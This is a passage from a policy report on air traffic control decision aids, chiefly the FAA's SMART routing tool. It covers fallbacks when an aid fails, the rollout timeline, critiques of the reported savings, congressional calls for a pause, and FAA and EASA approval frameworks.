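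The stop also came about 24 minutes after the trouble began, so controllers had to handle the first part of it in normal traffic. They have backup radios for this. *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop* (Scribner, 2026) cites the FAA as saying that switching to them seldom takes more than 60 seconds in a typical outage. The switch is quick, but 60 seconds is still half of the longest warning that a short-term conflict alert gives.

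### Fallbacks and practice

Reducing the traffic is the most obvious fallback, but it works slowly. Suppose a controller can safely handle 30 aircraft with an aid and 20 without it. If 30 are in the sector and each spends 15 minutes there, about two leave every minute. When the aid stops, the number takes five minutes to fall to 20 even if no aircraft enter, and ten minutes if arrivals fall by half. Neighbouring sectors may be unable to hold traffic back if they have lost the same aid. On 13 November, most of the en-route centres had problems at the same time.

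A centre could avoid the problem by never accepting more than 20 aircraft, but then the aid would add no capacity, which is often the reason for buying it. A better approach is for the aid to keep traffic in a state that gives the controller time to take over if it fails. Mallard already checks that its plans would stay safe through 15 minutes of radio failure. If every plan passed a similar check for loss of the aid, the controller could spend 93 seconds or even five minutes rebuilding the picture before anything urgent happened. The centre could then accept only as many extra aircraft as the plans could keep safe for that long without the aid. This seems the most promising fallback, though it would not help with an aircraft in distress or a mistake in the plan itself.

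Handing flights back in stages can help if the aid is getting worse but still works. It makes sense to start with flights that will soon need a clearance, end with settled overflights, and keep interacting aircraft together. If the aid stops suddenly, there is no time for stages, so the controller needs a list of its last clearances, stored on a system that doesn't depend on the aid. The backup also has to be independent of whatever caused the failure. In Zurich the backup telephone had its own fault, and according to Bedford the American cascade spread along the backup line. Nobody seems to have compared staged and sudden handback in an experiment with working controllers.

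All of these fallbacks depend on controllers still being able to do the work. A National Academies Press publication warned that some degree of system failure is inevitable "no matter how well the system is engineered and tested", and that US facilities increasingly relied on controllers' skills to make up for ageing equipment. Aids could weaken those skills. Arathi Sethumadhavan, whose trainees detected fewer collisions after losing more automation, told General Aviation News that controllers tend to become "overly reliant on the automation" and then find it hard to take back control.

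Real failures will be too rare to keep controllers in practice. If an aid is unavailable for one hour in a thousand, a controller who works 1,200 hours a year will go without it for about an hour a year, perhaps on a quiet night. Centres therefore need to schedule practice without the aid. Some sessions should remove it halfway through, because the controller then has to rebuild a picture of the traffic with a full sector, rather than building it up gradually as flights arrive. These sessions should preferably come late in a shift, since fatigue makes missed conflicts harder to catch.

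Noticing wrong advice is the hardest skill to practise. Instructors could plant errors in simulated traffic, such as a proposal that ignores one aircraft, and record how many controllers catch them and how much time is left when they do. The errors would have to be rare, or controllers would learn to expect them. No experiment described here shows how often controllers need such practice, so a centre should measure their unaided performance before introducing an aid and keep testing it afterwards.

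## How aids are approved and introduced

Before an aid goes into service, someone has to decide that it is safe enough, train the people who will use it, and plan how to check whether it works. The FAA took SMART, its new routing tool, from contract to nationwide use in less than five months, and critics in Congress doubt that the agency did these things properly. SMART is a flow-management aid, so its mistakes should rarely cause immediate danger.

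### From contract to nationwide use

The Air Current reported that by April 2026 FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford was leading the project personally, and that Palantir, Thales and Air Space Intelligence were competing for it. Air Space Intelligence, a fairly small company that already sold routing software to airlines, won the contract in June. FedScoop reported that the contract runs for 12 years and is worth nearly $876 million.

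The FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) explains that the money also pays the company to build Flow Management Data and Services, the new data system for the agency's national Command Center, and that SMART is an addition to that system. The FAA wanted both because its planners have to gather weather, airport capacity and other data from many screens and spreadsheets, and they often react to bottlenecks after they form. The agency hopes to spot some bottlenecks days, weeks or months ahead.

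The plan in June was to begin in high-level en-route airspace and expand as the FAA validated the process, according to Aviation Week's *FAA Expands On New ATC Software Deployment Details*. Limited operations started on 21 September with flights at the three main Washington-area airports. On 10 November the FAA announced that it was extending SMART to all 22 en-route centres. Ryan (2026), in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*, and Pope (2026), in *FAA expands SMART air traffic tool*, describe how a recommendation reaches a sector:

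1. SMART combines about 200 data streams, including weather, flight paths, traffic volumes and controller staffing, and predicts where demand will exceed capacity.
2. FAA specialists in Washington study the results and send scheduling recommendations to the Command Center in Warrenton, Virginia.
3. The Command Center passes them to the facilities that handle the airspace.
4. Local managers decide whether to act on them.
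5. Controllers keep the aircraft separated, as before.

Suppose a sector can take 18 aircraft at once and SMART predicts 22 at five o'clock. The specialists recommend sending four of them through a neighbouring sector, which expects 12 and can normally take 18. If that sector is short of a controller and can take only 14, its manager should refuse, because the four extra aircraft would bring its total to 16. SMART receives staffing data, but a manager may learn that someone has gone home ill before this appears in the data.

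The specialists, the Command Center and the local managers can each stop a bad recommendation. If each group independently catches half of the bad ones, one in eight gets through. But if the Command Center and the local managers assume the specialists have already checked, half get through. How often each group changes or rejects a recommendation is therefore more informative than the number of reviewers.

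### The 180 flights

The FAA's main evidence of benefit is that SMART helped to reroute 180 flights between 21 September and 10 November, saving an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel per flight, or about 30 hours and 14,400 gallons in total. According to Pope, these flights were in the Washington area. The rerouted flights averaged 3.6 a day, at three airports that together handle well over a thousand flights daily, though a limited trial would naturally start small.

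The average savings of ten minutes and 80 gallons of fuel are plausible together. A Boeing 737 burns very roughly 800 gallons an hour at cruising altitude, so ten minutes less in the air would save about 130 gallons. The average is probably lower because many of the flights used smaller jets or because some of the saved time was on the ground.

Neither Ryan nor Pope reports what the FAA compared the flights with, and the choice could change the answer completely. For example, a hypothetical flight might normally take 90 minutes. SMART predicts that a storm will delay it by 25 minutes, so planners give it a route that takes 98 minutes. The storm turns out weaker than forecast, and similar flights that keep the old route are delayed by only 6 minutes.

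| Compared with | Time on the old route | Saving from the new route |
|---|---|---|
| The normal flight time | 90 minutes | -8 minutes |
| The normal time plus the predicted delay | 115 minutes | 17 minutes |
| Similar flights that kept the old route | 96 minutes | -2 minutes |

The second comparison would credit SMART with a large saving on a flight that it slowed down. If the 180 reroutes were just shorter paths through empty airspace, the comparison would be much easier and the FAA's figure more believable. The fuel saving suggests they were, since a longer route flown to avoid waiting at the gate would usually burn more fuel.

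Other missing figures matter too:

| Missing figure | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| What the FAA counts as SMART having "helped" | Planners rerouted flights before SMART existed and might have rerouted some of these anyway |
| Recommendations made and rejected | 180 accepted out of 200 would suggest good advice or lax checking; 180 out of 2,000 would mean a lot of screening for little gain |
| The spread of results | If 150 flights gained 13 minutes and 30 lost 5, the average would still be 10 |
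| Effects on other flights | A shortcut for one aircraft can delay others in the sector it enters |

The FAA could have answered most of these questions by withholding half of the acceptable reroutes at random and comparing the flights. At 3.6 flights a day, the planned 90-day evaluation would have covered 324 flights. If delays typically vary by about 30 minutes from flight to flight, a trial of that size would have had about an 85% chance of detecting a saving of 10 minutes. The nationwide expansion came after 50 days, when the chance would have been only about 60%. Both percentages are somewhat too high because flights caught in the same storm have similar delays.

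None of these numbers is evidence of whether the flights stayed safely separated. Even if the FAA had reported that all 180 did, the true rate of losses of separation could be as high as 1.7% at 95% confidence, which would be far too high. To study safety, the agency would have to check whether the sectors that received the rerouted traffic became overloaded and whether their controllers had more conflicts to resolve.

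The savings are also small compared with the contract, which costs about $73 million a year if spread evenly. If a saved minute is worth an illustrative $100 to an airline, SMART would need about 200 such reroutes a day to cover that cost. It doesn't have to cover all of it, because the contract also pays for the Command Center's data system. Nationwide use should produce far more reroutes, but results from the first 50 days do not show that SMART will reach that scale.

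### The dispute

According to The Jerusalem Post's *FAA asked to pause use of Washington-area flight management AI tool*, Bedford told Reuters that SMART would be "transformational" and argued that better tools lead to better decisions. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called it essentially "dumb AI" and emphasised that controllers remain in charge. This is a fair answer to fears of software directing aircraft, but limiting what SMART does by itself also makes its benefits depend more on the people who review and carry out its advice.

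Airlines for America, which represents the major US carriers, strongly supports the project. It told NPR that SMART could improve safety, capacity and efficiency, but acknowledged that the work was at an early stage. Its chief executive, Chris Sununu, said in June that airlines were working closely with the FAA on it. The lawmakers who asked for a pause, however, cited airline officials who thought the tool was not ready to transform flight operations immediately.

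Airlines have experience with the company's earlier product. Bret Peyton of Alaska Airlines said in OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026) that the airline's dispatchers were sceptical at first and needed some persuading that the software was an aid that wouldn't "run rogue". That is encouraging, but dispatchers plan flights for one airline, while the FAA has the different and larger problem of weighing a shortcut for one carrier against its effect on everyone else.

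In NPR's *Aviation regulators turn to AI to help manage the nation's airspace* (2026), the controllers' union, the National Air Traffic Controllers Association, said it had "not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation of SMART" and could not judge the effect on controllers. Dave Riley, a retired controller, expected "another tool in the toolbox" and wasn't worried about safety, because controllers would still separate the traffic. But he doubted that SMART would do much about the shortage of controllers. On the day SMART launched, a cut telecommunications line forced the FAA to pause flights in the Northeast, which no routing tool could have prevented.

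On 9 October, 25 members of Congress asked the FAA to stop using SMART until it had answered their questions. They wrote that they had seen no safety evaluation or test reports and knew of no effort to train staff (Shepardson, 2026, *Lawmakers ask FAA to pause use of new AI tool*). One of them, Don Beyer, had said a week earlier that a talk with Bedford had eased some of his worries (Graham, 2026, *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*).

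The FAA replied through the press that it was still testing SMART, training employees and assessing the programme. According to Airways' *Lawmakers Urge FAA to Pause AI Air Traffic Management System*, it had also said that staff review every recommendation and that SMART cannot take control of an aircraft. These are real safeguards, but they leave open the lawmakers' questions about how accurate the predictions are in severe weather, how SMART behaves when its data degrade, and whether the FAA shortened any safety reviews to meet the launch date. Ryan and Pope note that the November announcement did not address the questions about testing and training either.

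Democrats on the House transportation committee had asked for an audit in October. On 24 November, two weeks after the expansion, 24 House Democrats led by Rick Larsen wrote to the FAA again. They objected to the "sudden expansion of a largely untested system" and asked the FAA to provide, by 30 November, the data behind the system's validation and the plans for an outage (The Jerusalem Post's *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*). They also cited reports that the FAA might have retaliated against employees who raised safety concerns. The FAA declined to comment and said it would respond to the lawmakers directly.

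The letter also mentioned the nationwide ground stop of 13 November, although the FAA has ruled out SMART as a cause (Ryan, 2026, *Lawmakers Question FAA’s Nationwide AI Rollout*).

The FAA is probably right that SMART poses little immediate danger, and the lawmakers are right that the agency has not shown publicly that the tool is ready. Their best argument is that an evaluation should inform the decision to expand, yet the FAA expanded 40 days before the planned evaluation was to end. The agency may have had good internal results by then, but if so, it could have published them with little difficulty.

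### What approval asks of an aid

An approval process has to establish what could go wrong, how likely and how serious it would be, and what would stop it. The answers for a flow-management aid are very different from those for a tactical aid, such as software that proposes headings.

| Question | SMART | Aid that proposes headings |
|---|---|---|
| What could a wrong answer cause? | Delay or an overloaded sector | A loss of separation within minutes |
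| Who can catch it? | Three groups of staff, often with plenty of time | One controller, perhaps within 39 seconds, as in the earlier example |
| What should the developer measure? | Predicted against actual traffic, including on stormy days | Unsafe proposals, and how many of them controllers catch |
| What happens if it stops? | Planners go back to their existing tools | The controller has to rebuild the picture of the traffic |

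The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes a planning layer that works alongside existing systems, so at present planners could switch it off. That may change soon, because an outage could be much more disruptive once the Command Center depends on the new data system underneath it.

In the United States, the FAA both runs air traffic control and regulates it. Its air traffic staff follow a procedure called safety risk management, in which they describe the new system, identify hazards, analyse and assess the risks, and decide how to reduce them. The lawmakers asked whether anyone had completed and signed the resulting document for SMART, and whether the FAA had formally decided to put the tool into service. Both questions are routine, and the FAA would settle much of the dispute if it answered yes to both and provided the documents.

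The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance adds principles for software that learns from data. It recommends introducing AI gradually, starting where the risk is low, which supports beginning with flow management. It also distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in use. The FAA can test a fixed version once before release, but has to keep checking one that changes. The agency says SMART continuously updates its forecasts, but this could mean only that a fixed model receives new data. The lawmakers asked which models SMART uses.

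A 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office lists AI in traffic control systems among uses presumed to be "high-impact". For these uses, federal agencies must test the software before deployment, assess its impact with an independent review and train the people who operate it. An agency can decide in writing that a particular use is not high-impact. The FAA could argue that SMART is not, because it only informs the people who make decisions. The lawmakers asked to see either the written decision or the test results.

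### EASA's levels

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) classifies AI by how much it does and how much authority the human keeps. Its 2024 guidance defines level 1 as assistance, level 2 as human-AI teaming and level 3 as advanced automation, and splits each level into two parts.

| Level | What the software does | Human authority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | Gathers or analyses information | Full | A display of predicted congestion |
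| 1B | Supports a decision | Full | A proposed heading that the controller speaks to the pilot |
| 2A | Carries out what the human has directed | Full | The same heading, sent by data link when the controller accepts it |
| 2B | Decides and acts under human supervision | Partial | AWARE's execution mode, which acts after 30 seconds |
| 3A | Decides and acts, and alerts the human when needed | Limited | Software that handles a quiet sector and calls a controller if it can't cope |
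| 3B | Decides and acts without supervision | None | A sector with no controller |

At EASA's level 2A, called cooperation, the software helps the human with the human's own task. At level 2B, called collaboration, the human and the software work towards a shared goal and need shared situation awareness. Most of the teaming research described so far is about level 2B or aims to reach it.

SMART's congestion displays belong at level 1A. Its recommendations belong at 1B, as does an aid that proposes a heading for the controller to speak. The levels are useful for deciding what the human has to be able to do, but they don't measure danger. A mistake by one 1B aid can delay a few flights, while a mistake by another can put two aircraft on a collision course, so a regulator has to consider the possible harm separately.

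A small change can also move a tactical aid up a level. If the aid sends its proposed heading by data link when the controller clicks, it becomes 2A. If it sends the heading unless the controller objects, it becomes 2B, although the display may look almost the same. An approval for one setting therefore shouldn't cover the others, and the software should prevent a centre from switching to a higher level without a new assessment.

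The difficulty with SMART is deciding who can refuse a recommendation. Local managers have full authority to do so, but the controller who works the sector may not. Airways points out that the lawmakers asked whether controllers and traffic specialists can override a recommendation after their managers have accepted it. If they can't, SMART assists managers, but controllers experience its recommendations as instructions about what traffic to expect.

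In November 2025, EASA proposed detailed requirements for trustworthy AI in a notice, NPA 2025-07. The requirements cover software assurance, human factors and ethics, and are meant to help aviation meet the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Comments closed in February 2026. The notice sets out a general framework, and a further proposal is planned to apply it to particular parts of aviation. It is not binding until EASA adopts a final text. European developers can use the draft to see what evidence they are likely to need, but meeting its requirements does not give them approval.

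Under a 2023 European regulation, EASA certifies equipment that supports separation between aircraft, but flow-management equipment normally needs only a statement of compliance. On that approach, SMART would face a lighter approval process than a tactical aid, which seems right as long as someone checks its effect on sector loads.

### The controllers' part

The union did not help design SMART, but that does not prove the design is bad. The main users are specialists and managers, and the FAA may have consulted them. But controllers handle the resulting traffic, and they know things that are hard to find in 200 data streams. For example, a route may look empty on SMART's display when two sectors have informally agreed to avoid it at busy times.

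Consulting controllers early makes it easier to change the design. While the system was still a set of requirements, experts in the CODA workshops found that five seconds was too short for a veto. If the developers had discovered this after installation, they would have had to change working software and retrain its users. The experts were all experienced instructors, though, so a design team would also need to consult newer controllers and people from facilities with different traffic.

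Training for SMART has to teach local managers how to operate it, when its predictions are unreliable and what to check before accepting one. They also need practice with recommendations they should refuse, such as the one that would have put 16 aircraft in a sector with room for 14. Several sources had told the lawmakers that front-line staff got only a few days' notice of the Washington launch, or none. Airways found no details of what SMART-specific training local decision-makers had completed or how the FAA had assessed them.

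Procter and Rouncefield found that British controllers learned where they could trust their tools through years of use and from colleagues on the same watch. The FAA can't give 22 centres that experience in a few weeks, but it could help them gather it faster. Each centre could record why it rejected recommendations, ask the affected controllers how the accepted ones turned out, and share both with the other centres. This would also give the FAA the rejection figures missing from its announcement.
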